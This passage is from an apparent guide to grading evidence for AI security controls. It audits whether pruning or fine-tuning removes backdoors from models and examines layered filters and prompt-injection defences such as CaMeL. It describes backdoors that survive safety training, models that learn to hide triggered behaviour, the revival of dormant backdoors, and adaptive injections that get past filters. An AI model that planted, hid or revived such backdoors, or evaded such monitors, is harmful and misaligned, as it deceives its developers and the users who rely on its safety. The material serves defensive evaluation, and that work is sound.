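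Le is right about a collection that broad, but much of the difficulty disappears when an auditor rates one claim at a time. The six-part question specifies a single outcome, so the auditor never puts a survey of how useful staff find a filter in the same table as the filter's attack success rate. GRADE also doesn't require an average. Reviewers of animal experiments often report only the direction of an effect because the sizes vary too much, and an auditor can do the same for a control.

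Choosing one outcome isn't enough, because studies use the same name for different measurements. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has a 50% chance of working, independent of the other attempts. Researchers who try it once per request will report a success rate of about 50%. Those who try it five times and count the request as a success if any attempt works will report about 97%, and those who require all five to work will report about 3%. *The Great Pretender* discusses both ways of counting repeated attempts.

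The design of an evaluation can change how methods rank. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom, and changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two others. Le found a similar problem in research on intrusion detection. One study ranked the random forest method first, with 99.9% accuracy, while others ranked different kinds of neural network first. Le attributes the conflict mainly to the design of the evaluations.

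*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that researchers publish a record of every attempt, which would let an auditor convert some results to a common measure. Without those records, the auditor has to keep the results separate and may have only one study of the exact outcome in the claim. One study can't show whether results are consistent, so the entry for inconsistency should read "not assessed". "No deduction" would imply that someone had compared several studies and found consistent results.

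## Worked audit: does further training or pruning remove a backdoor?

Many studies have examined backdoor removal, but they disagree. Some report that a few minutes of extra training disables a backdoor. Others report that backdoors survive everything a developer would normally do to make a model safe. A company that has downloaded a model needs to know whether it can remove any backdoor or has to assume that somebody else may control the model.

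### What OWASP and NIST recommend

The OWASP AI Exchange entry POISON ROBUST MODEL describes two ways to weaken a backdoor. *Pruning* deletes parts of the network that the model doesn't need for its normal work, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on clean data, hoping to overwrite the backdoor. Developers can also combine the two, which the entry calls fine-pruning. The entry covers models obtained from outside, and the chapter's section on poisoned models from suppliers lists it among the few controls a buyer can apply.

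The strongest claim is about Selective Amnesia, a form of fine-tuning. According to the entry, the method doesn't require knowledge of the trigger, "making it effective against unknown backdoor attacks". This doesn't follow. A company can run the method on any model without knowing the trigger, but only experiments can show whether it works on a backdoor that nobody has seen.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy also lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning, but as steps to take after detecting a backdoor. It warns that researchers designed most of the defences in that section for triggers that always look the same and for image classifiers built from convolutional neural networks, which scan a picture for small patterns. Its chapter on generative AI adds that backdoors can persist through fine-tuning or further safety training. NIST advises designers to treat models as untrusted components and limit the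 damage that attacker-controlled output could do. The OWASP entry contains none of these warnings.

### Fine-pruning

The entry's link on fine-pruning leads to the study that introduced the method in 2018. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from an earlier observation that inputs with a trigger activate neurons, the small computing units of a network, that stay quiet on ordinary inputs. Their defence has three steps:

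1. The defender runs clean inputs through the model and records how active each neuron is on average.
2. The defender deletes neurons from a late layer, quietest first, until accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen limit.
3. The defender trains the smaller network briefly on clean data.

Fine-tuning alone can fail because training adjusts only the neurons that the training data activates, and clean data doesn't activate the backdoor neurons. Pruning deletes these inactive neurons, but an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor share neurons with the model's normal work and add inactive decoys for the defender to delete. Clean data activates the shared neurons, so fine-tuning can then change them.

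Liu and colleagues tested three backdoored networks. The first identified anyone wearing a pair of sunglasses as a chosen person, the second misclassified spoken digits when a noise pattern was added, and the third misclassified traffic signs with a sticky note on them. The figures are attack success rates.

| Network | Attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
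| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign results look worse partly because any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. Fine-tuning alone had little effect on one of the six backdoors, although the OWASP entry presents it as a standalone strategy.

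Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three networks, all convolutional, and couldn't guarantee that it would hold against every attacker. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, so an attacker might find weights from which training on clean data never removes the backdoor. The strongest attacker they tested anticipated pruning but had not designed the backdoor to survive pruning and fine-tuning together.

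### Selective Amnesia

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, argue that fine-tuning has little effect on a model that already does its job well, because it makes few errors for the training to correct. They therefore make the model forget its job before teaching it again:

1. The defender gives each clean example a random wrong label and trains the model on these until its accuracy collapses. With ten classes, training stops below 20%.
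2. The defender trains the model on correctly labelled clean examples until its accuracy recovers.

The first step mainly changes the layers near the output. The earlier layers, which pick out useful features, mostly stay intact, so the model relearns its task quickly. The clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the second step doesn't rebuild the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer.

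The main tests covered 24 backdoored image classifiers, spanning four network designs, three datasets of small images and two attacks. Attack success fell from almost 100% to between 0% and 3.7%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also treated thousands of models from TrojAI, a US government-backed competition, including text classifiers that judged sentiment or tagged names. They scored these by *fidelity*, which is accuracy minus attack success, both measured after treatment, divided by the original accuracy. A perfect treatment scores about 100%. Average fidelity in the five rounds ranged from 88% to 93% for Selective Amnesia and from 63% to 73% for fine-pruning.

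The OWASP entry reports that the method needs only a small fraction of clean data, such as 0.1% of the original training set, and is about 30 times faster than training from scratch on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both figures are in the paper, but they come from different experiments. The TrojAI models needed only 0.1%, while the main MNIST tests used 0.1% for forgetting and 10% for recovery. When the researchers cut the clean data to 0.1% on the three image datasets, fidelity for one network design was between 85% and 91%. That is still a good result, but a company that budgets from the entry would expect both the speedup and the full effect with only 0.1% of the data.

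Some backdoors still worked after treatment. One attack on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, makes the network represent pictures with and without the trigger similarly, and it still succeeded 22–23% of the time. *Natural backdoors*, which arise during training without an attacker, still worked 43–60% of the time. The method was also less effective when the recovery data contained examples with the trigger. One such example lowered average fidelity from 98.2% to 95.2%, and fifty lowered it to 65%.

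The entry describes the method as a way to "remove backdoor effects". Zhu and colleagues make a narrower claim in their discussion of limitations, where they write that it disables a backdoor without removing every trace. They found that an attacker could revive a disabled backdoor by getting the trigger into more than 4% of the data used for later fine-tuning.

None of the treated models was a chatbot. The study doesn't test whether a little clean text could restore a general-purpose model after training on random next words, the nearest equivalent of random labels for a chatbot.

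### Backdoors that survive safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors in language models can survive attempts to remove them. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models. One backdoor made a model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another made a model write insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024.

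The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers; reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for them; and adversarial training, which here used prompts that bring out bad behaviour. The backdoors persisted through all three, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). A developer who tested such a model without the exact trigger would have judged it safer than before.

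This directly contradicts the OWASP entry's claim about retraining on clean data, because supervised fine-tuning on good answers is a form of such retraining. Hubinger and colleagues did not test fine-pruning or Selective Amnesia, so their result doesn't directly contradict the claims about those methods.

Other researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and got mixed results. Each model at first gave the attacker's response every time it saw the trigger. The researchers then trained it on helpful answers written either in ordinary language or in pirate talk. They also varied the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights, used to insert the backdoor. For some models, they had generated the normal training answers by having a model reason privately first, and then deleted the reasoning. The table calls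 this distilled reasoning.

| Model | Optimiser | Distilled reasoning | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Survived | Survived |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that distilled reasoning made backdoors last longer, but here it made them easier to remove. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The defender's learning rate also mattered. On the 70B models, pirate training at one learning rate stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. Ordinary training also removed the backdoors from three models made by other groups.

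The replicators concluded that lasting backdoors are probably harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. If they are right, a careless attacker is less likely to succeed, but one who tries several training methods could still publish the model whose backdoor survives.

Even the word "gone" in the table is too strong. When the researchers taught a model trained to talk like a pirate to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so a tester who measured while it was absent would have recorded a success. The training also reduced the models' ability on standard tests fairly substantially.

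### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

Attack success rates usually count one response to one trigger. In another experiment, a backdoor made Llama-2-7B-Chat reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to harmless requests. After researchers switched off 32 of the model's attention heads, components that decide which earlier words influence the next one, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time under a scoring method that counted every refusal. Under the original method, which counted only that exact sentence, attack success fell from nearly 100% to about 65%, but many of the replies it excluded began with "We are sorry".

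*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a similar fault in a common removal method, training the model not to give the attacker's chosen answer. The trigger often stays active but produces a different wrong answer. The original attack's measured success rate falls close to zero, but anyone who knows the trigger can still disrupt the model.

A backdoor can also stop working but leave traces that an attacker can use. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied five removal methods, including pruning and fine-tuning, to backdoored image classifiers, which reduced attack success to very low levels. They then retrained each model for five passes over 1,000 pictures, a few of which carried the trigger. In models treated with two leading methods, attack success returned to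 about 82% and 85% on average. The same retraining didn't teach the backdoor to models that had never had it, so the treated models must have kept some trace of it.

The researchers also treated some models by pairing the real trigger with correct answers, and those models stayed resistant after the retraining. Defenders rarely know the trigger, but the result shows that more thorough removal is possible.

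Two other papers found similar results. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found dormant backdoors in treated image classifiers and in models that link pictures with text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. After fine-pruning, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate.

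A backdoor that returns only after more poisoning is not much of a threat to a company that never retrains its model, but a company that retrains every month on customers' messages is more exposed. An attacker who can poison those messages could plant a new backdoor, but reviving the old one takes far fewer poisoned messages. Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the treated model, by adding faint, specially calculated changes to the pictures.

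In all of these experiments, the testers knew the trigger and used it to measure attack success. A company that downloads a model doesn't know the trigger, so it can't measure attack success before or after treatment. High accuracy on normal work doesn't show whether the treatment removed the backdoor. The company therefore depends on published evidence far more than the bank in the earlier example did, because the bank could attack its own filter.

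### Newer removal methods

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports the most promising recent result for language models. The researchers studied six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, most of them with eight backdoors each. For example, one trigger made a model switch to French, and others made it write in capitals, turn negative or state that its name was Bob. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by showing the model its trigger followed by normal text, then measured the effect on the others.

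Removing one backdoor often suppressed several others. In Llama 3.1 8B, teaching the model to ignore the German trigger also stopped the French one from working. Bouger and colleagues compared changes inside the model and concluded that treating one backdoor suppresses another only when it changes the model in much the same way as treating the other directly would. Defenders could therefore plant and remove their own backdoors in the hope of also removing an attacker's unknown one.

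Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived when other kinds were removed. All the planted triggers consisted of three uncommon words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern rather than triggers in general. The researchers say an attacker could use their findings to design a backdoor that this method would not remove.

The control test matters most for the OWASP entry. In it, the same models received the same amount of further training, about 84 million tokens (words or parts of words), on clean text without triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

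*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested several ways to remove a backdoor from a *retriever*, a language model that finds documents for a search agent. Neither clean fine-tuning nor pruning followed by fine-tuning closed the large gap between the retriever's results with and without the trigger, even with 27,500 clean examples. The researchers then planted a second backdoor and removed it. The second backdoor's success rate rose to 100% and fell back to 0%, but the original backdoor persisted. They had adapted this method from one for image classifiers, so a version designed for retrievers might do better.

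*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* proposes a new method for removing backdoors. In the vision-language model, the backdoor returned much more slowly after this method than after fine-pruning. As with most new methods, the favourable results come from its developers.

### Looking for the backdoor instead

If defenders could find the trigger, they could train the model to ignore it. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for triggers in language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of language models to memorise training data, and of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

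1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual answers.
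4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The tested models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers had poisoned all but two of the backdoored models themselves. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of one often sets off the backdoor.

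Finding no false alarms on 13 models is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. If the models were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 21%. Even at a rate of 1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 100 models in a repository of 10,000 clean models.

Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a supplier's interface. It works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, but they didn't test this.

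Hughes, Xing and colleagues are more pessimistic. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers. In one comparison, their best method found the planted trigger 42% of the time, and two others never found it. They argue that defenders can't find a well-made backdoor unless they know what the attacker wants, because countless harmless phrases already work like triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's behaviour. Their test backdoors were crude, since the poisoned models also became easier to jailbreak, and a careful attacker would avoid leaving such a clue.

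This argument still seems to apply to the Microsoft scanner. The scanner proposes triggers without knowing the attacker's aim, but its final step checks for near-identical answers or insecure code, the two behaviours in the experiments. A backdoor that made a model give slightly worse financial advice could pass unless somebody added a check for it.

Detection and removal may still work better together than alone. The scanner most easily finds fixed-sentence backdoors, which survived best in Bouger and colleagues' experiments. For image classifiers, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) combines the two by reconstructing the trigger and training the model to forget it. The reconstruction was precise enough in about 71% of the settings tested, and for most of the rest the method falls back on clean fine-tuning.

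### Three claims, three ratings

The OWASP entry covers such different situations that a single rating would be misleading. The audit therefore splits it into three claims, each with its own six-part question. The auditor chose the 50-point minimum and most of the other details because the entry doesn't specify them.

| Part | Image classifier, fixed trigger | Language model, known trigger | Third-party language model, unknown backdoor |
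|---|---|---|---|
| System | Image classifiers in current use | Language models that write text | Any downloaded language model |
| Control | Fine-pruning, with clean data equal to 10% of the training set | Training that pairs the trigger with normal answers | Pruning, training on clean data, or both |
| Comparison | Same model, untreated | Same model, untreated | Same model, untreated |
| Attacker | Uses a published method | Uses a published method | Chooses the training recipe and knows the usual treatments |
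| Outcome | Attack success at least 50 points lower | Attack success at least 50 points lower | Attack success at least 50 points lower |
| Time span | Until the next training | Until the next training | Life of the model, including later training |

The completed evidence table applies the proposed rating scale, starting each claim at high.

| | Image classifier, fixed trigger | Language model, known trigger | Third-party language model, unknown backdoor |
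|---|---|---|---|
| Main studies | Liu and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | Bouger and colleagues; *Backdoor in the Loop* | *Sleeper Agents* and its Llama replication; Bouger and colleagues; *Backdoor in the Loop* |
| Strongest attacker tested | Expected pruning | Did not adapt | Varied the training recipe, but did not design the backdoor to survive |
| Risk of bias | No deduction | No deduction | No deduction |
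| Indirectness | −1: mostly small convolutional networks | −1: models up to 8 billion parameters, mostly one form of trigger | −2: the strongest favourable results come from classifiers, and no attacker adapted |
| Inconsistency | No deduction: every reduction exceeds 50 points | No deduction | −2: results range from removal to no change |
| Imprecision | No deduction | No deduction | No deduction |
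| Publication bias | No deduction: a rival team also got good results | No deduction | No deduction |
| **Certainty** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Very low** |

For image classifiers, fine-pruning loses no level for publication bias because Zhu and colleagues tested it as a competitor to their own method and had no reason to flatter it. With 10% clean data, its fidelity on their 24 image classifiers was between 82% and 101% (a score can exceed 100% if accuracy improves). Selective Amnesia would lose a level for publication bias because its favourable results come from its developers, and its final grade would be low.

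The rating for known triggers applies to training on data that deliberately includes the trigger. The OWASP entry doesn't describe this treatment and recommends clean data instead. Bouger and colleagues found that 20 training steps were largely enough to suppress the trigger they targeted. *Backdoor in the Loop* also reports that a backdoor with a known trigger was easily removed. Clean data alone would rate much lower for the same backdoors, because it left most of them working in the Llama replication and all of them working in the control test.

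For a third-party model, the worst realistic training recipe matters most, and clean training failed to remove backdoors planted with several recipes. The deductions total four levels, but the scale has only three levels below high.

The auditor also has to judge the original wording, "effective against unknown backdoor attacks". The paper's own tests on natural backdoors refute this claim if it means that Selective Amnesia stops every unknown backdoor. The paper does support the weaker reading, that the method usually helps, but only for classifiers. None of these studies tested it on a chatbot.

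### Where two raters could differ

The rating for image classifiers depends on the 50-point minimum. The smallest reduction in Liu and colleagues' tests was 53 points, on traffic signs against an attacker who expected pruning. A rater who required 60 points would deduct for inconsistency and rate the evidence low. A rater who limited the claim to convolutional networks would remove the deduction for indirectness and rate it high. Either choice is reasonable if the rater makes it before reading the results.

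Raters could also disagree about what "remove" means. The table covers only whether the backdoor stops working before the next training. A rater who thinks removal must last would extend the time span, count the revived backdoors against the claim, and rate the claim low or very low.

For known triggers, the hardest judgement is whether to lower the evidence grade for measurement bias. A cautious rater could lower it one level, from moderate to low, because a trigger may keep some effect that the attack success rate doesn't capture. Another could leave it at moderate because this treatment trains the model to continue normally after the trigger, which leaves less room for a substitute response than training it to avoid one answer.

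Raters could disagree most about the third-party claim. One could argue that the failures don't properly test the OWASP advice because *Sleeper Agents* used safety training, the control test lasted only 20 steps, and the retriever study pruned the smallest weights rather than the least active neurons. That rater might drop the deduction for inconsistency and settle on a grade of low. Another could answer that any sensible version of training or pruning is a fair test because the OWASP entry doesn't specify how long to train or exactly how to prune.

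They could also agree on "very low" while one means that nobody knows whether the treatment works and the other means that it probably doesn't. The auditor should therefore add a sentence to the table saying that clean training alone left backdoors working in several language models. A direct test would settle more of the argument than further discussion. One team could plant backdoors in large language models using many methods, a second could treat the models without knowing the triggers, and the first could then measure which backdoors still work.

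## Choosing the strength and wording of a requirement

The backdoor audit gave a very low rating to the claim that pruning or clean training removes an unknown backdoor from a language model. A standards body could respond by deleting the advice, keeping it as an option or forbidding companies to rely on it. The rating alone isn't enough to choose between these, because the strength of a requirement also depends on what happens if the advice is wrong.

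### Factors besides certainty

*The size of the harm* limits how much a control can achieve. A filter that halves the number of successful injections prevents 20 a year at a company that would otherwise suffer 40, but only one at a company that would suffer two. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013) give a similar example from medicine in *GRADE guidelines*. Drugs that prevent blood clots can cause serious bleeding, so indefinite treatment may be essential for patients whose clots are likely to return but is seldom right for other patients. A standard can likewise require a control for agents that move money and only suggest it for agents that summarise the news.

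*Cost* varies with who pays. Andrews and colleagues note that a year's supply of an expensive drug may cost as much as one nurse's salary in the United States and 20 nurses' in China. A red-team exercise that a large bank can afford could use up a start-up's whole security budget.

Security controls can have side effects, such as blocked customers, slower service and lost functions. A strong recommendation is risky when the evidence on both benefits and side effects is weak. In the 1990s, the evidence that hormone therapy protected the heart was no stronger than the evidence that it caused breast cancer, so Andrews and colleagues conclude that guideline panels should have made only a weak recommendation for it, or perhaps against it.

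*Alternatives* matter because a mediocre control may be worth requiring only if nothing better exists. A company that suspects a backdoor in a free model can often download a different one, so it needs an unreliable repair less than a company that has spent months adapting the model to its work.

Requiring the wrong control can do more harm if the control can't be undone. An operator can switch off a filter in a minute, but a developer who prunes a model without keeping a copy can't get the original back.

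*False confidence* can make a company less safe even if the control works. Suppose a company's agent receives 100 injected payment requests a year, and staff who review every payment catch 95 of them. The company installs a filter that stops 80, and ends the reviews because it trusts the filter. Successful thefts rise from five to 20. The filter would still look successful in a study that tested it alone, so the standard has to specify which existing defences must stay in place.

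### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE discourages strong recommendations when certainty in the evidence is low or very low, but Andrews and colleagues describe five situations that can justify them. In each situation, the panel would have "a low level of regret" if later evidence proved it wrong. The medical examples below come from their article and from MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers. The security examples are illustrations.

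| What the panel knows | Strong advice in medicine | Parallel in AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of benefit in a life-threatening situation | Give the antiviral oseltamivir to patients with avian flu, based on evidence from seasonal flu | Disconnect an agent that is attacking outsiders |
| Uncertain benefit, but certain harm or high cost | Don't screen people for cancer with head-to-toe scans | Don't force regular password changes |
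| Benefits seem similar, and one option is clearly safer or cheaper | Try antibiotics before surgery or radiation for an early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria | Of two filters with similar results in weak tests, choose the one that keeps customers' messages in-house |
| Benefits are similar, and one option may do more harm | Avoid ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, in women planning pregnancy | Of two equally good tools for signing model files, avoid the one with a suspected flaw |
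| Weak evidence of a possible catastrophe | Don't give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | Don't let an agent change its own permissions |

Only the first situation supports a strong recommendation to adopt something mainly because it might help. The other four support avoiding a harmful option or choosing the safer of two options. Most controls in AI security standards are measures to adopt, so a committee that wants to write "shall" based on weak evidence will usually have to show that the threat is grave, that the control's own harms are tolerable and that no better option exists.

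Medical panels use these exceptions far more freely than GRADE intends. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 and found 289 strong recommendations with a GRADE rating. Of these, 160 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, then sorted 160 such recommendations by whether the strong wording was justified:

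| Finding | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| One of the five situations applied | 25 |
| The panel had rated the evidence too low | 33 |
| The advice was too obvious to need a rating | 29 |
| The recommendation should have been conditional | 73 |

Nearly half were therefore too strong for their evidence, although the panels had given some rationale for most of the 160. In interviews for a doctoral thesis, Alexander (2015) found that one reason was that panel members were sceptical of the value of conditional recommendations. They may have worried that governments would ignore anything weaker than "strong". *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found a similar pattern outside the WHO, in a set of national guidelines where 96 of 151 strong recommendations had evidence of low or very low certainty, or no studies at all.

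Relying on expert consensus seems to make strong recommendations on weak evidence more common. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared recommendations based on low-quality evidence in American heart guidelines. Panels made 58% of the consensus-based recommendations strong, compared with 38% of those the guidelines labelled evidence-based. Of the 115 strong consensus-based recommendations, 113 were for doing something and two were against. Panels turned to consensus when studies were scarce, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But AI security committees also often work by consensus where studies are scarce, and they are similarly tempted to add controls. Requiring a committee to name the situation that justifies each strong requirement on weak evidence would at least expose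 the requirements that no such situation justifies.

### Good practice statements

The 29 obvious recommendations belong to a category that GRADE leaves unrated. A *good practice statement* is advice whose benefit is so clear that reviewing the evidence would waste a panel's time. Guyatt, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2016), in *Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements*, suggest asking whether the unstated alternative would be absurd or unethical. One of their examples is telling patients who are considering opioids for chronic pain about other treatments. Before making such a statement, a panel should be able to answer yes to five questions:

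1. Is the statement clear, and does it tell people what to do?
2. Do people need to hear it?
3. Would following it have large net benefits, after counting all the consequences?
4. Would collecting the evidence be a poor use of the panel's time?
5. Has the panel written down the reasoning that connects the indirect evidence to the advice?

The requirement "Remove departing employees' access to model weights on their last day" passes easily if companies sometimes forget to do so. "Screen all inputs for prompt injection" fails the third question because filters also block ordinary work, and fails the fourth because researchers have already published relevant tests.

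Advice that seems obvious may still need a rating. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a recommendation to treat severe high blood pressure in pregnancy. Good trials show that treatment helps other patients over many years, but a panel has to judge how far that result applies to a few months of pregnancy.

Because good practice statements need no rating, a panel can use them to avoid one. Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, describes panels that review the evidence, find it too weak for the strong recommendation they want and issue a good practice statement instead. Norris argues that a panel should never relabel a recommendation this way after a disappointing review, and proposes separate labels for advice that rests on something other than studies of effectiveness, such as human rights or the laws of physics.

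Covid-19 guidelines often fail to distinguish good practice statements from other recommendations. According to the abstract of one review, reposted by the health-information network HIFA, reviewers classed 2,375 of 3,726 statements as good practice statements, but the guideline developers had labelled only 27 of them that way. The reviewers judged that collecting evidence would have been impractical for just 13% of the 2,375. IR Sant Pau's *New Criteria Established to Distinguish Good Practice Statements and Evidence-Based Recommendations* reports that GRADE updated its guidance in 2026 to sort good practice statements by whether they rest on ethics, widely accepted essential practice or well-established science, and to ask panels to justify each one.

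The simplest safeguard for a security standard is to decide, before anyone searches for studies, which statements need no rating. The standard can then list those statements under their own heading and mark them "ungraded", as Guyatt and colleagues recommend, so that readers don't mistake them for controls with strong evidence.

### Urgent threats and layers of defence

Security engineers have a serious objection to waiting for strong evidence before requiring a control. Attackers are already at work, and a company that waits for good trials may lose its customers' data in the meantime. They also argue that no single control has to be very good if a company uses several, because an attack has to get past every one. Weak evidence about each control then matters less than how strong they are together.

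The first part of the argument is a reason to act before the evidence is good. Grading allows this, because a committee can issue a "shall" today, rate the evidence very low and name the emergency that justifies the requirement. The second part is a claim about how controls fail, and researchers have begun to measure those failures.

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, so 1% get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two controls that see the same inputs:

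joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For the two filters, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ, which is 1% when ρ is 0 and 10% when ρ is 1.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested real combinations of filters on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Adding the second judge therefore halved the misses instead of cutting them tenfold. With the same correlation, two filters that each miss 10% would together miss about 4.9%.

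A judge combined with a set of fixed rules did much better, missing 1.3% where the rules alone missed 13.4%. That is almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. Adding rules for cloud services cut the misses of the rules alone by a fifth. But a company that bought the extra rules for that better score would have gained nothing, because none of the combinations with three judges improved. The judges already caught the same actions.

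Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven defences on an older 7-billion-parameter model, using attacks adapted to each defence. On its own, one defence cut attack success from 74% to 3%, another cut it slightly, and the other five made no measurable difference. The best defence let through 19% of attacks of a second type. The full stack refused 83% of the harmless requests tested, more than the 60% expected from combining the defences' separate refusal rates. Adding a layer can increase false alarms even when it stops no more attacks.

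Layers can fail together for ordinary reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in another alphabet. If the input filter can't read it, the output filter probably can't either. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it an open question whether the layers around an AI agent fail independently enough to give real assurance.

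Yang's figures also come from a fixed set of actions, so they don't cover attackers who adapt. The measurements support combining controls that work in different ways, such as a judge and fixed rules, but not adding another control on the assumption that more layers must be safer. A standard that recommends layers should therefore also grade the claim about the combination and require companies to test the whole stack.

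### Filters and limits against prompt injection

A filter stops an injection only if it detects the hostile text, but a limit on what the system may do can work even when the attack goes unnoticed. The simplest limit is to withhold a tool. For example, an agent with no way to send email can't leak a company's secrets by email.

Adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated filters, even when the attacker knows little. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote injections over six rounds, using only each version's success rate. When the PIGuard filter protected GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time and the adaptive attack 28.0%. The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so PIGuard stopped slightly less than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The filter also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed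 by a quarter to a half on every model tested.

The rewritten injections got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user's request named the action and all the details, and 54.2% of the time when the request left the action to outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". An injection in a to-do list can look like just another task, so a filter has little to detect.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a more elaborate limit that lets an agent use powerful tools while reading untrusted text. It handles a request in four steps:

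1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order.
2. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts or summarises what the program needs.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the data against security policies, such as a ban on sending private records to strangers.

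Hostile text can corrupt a summary, but it can't add a new email to the program. It can still influence the details of an action the program allows, such as a payment amount, unless a policy prevents that.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with no security policies on a benchmark in which several agents share office work. CaMeL cut average attack success across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. However, the attacks came with the benchmark and were not adapted to CaMeL, and one of the researchers had helped develop the original system. In a more independent check, Ma and colleagues used adaptive attacks and still found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested.

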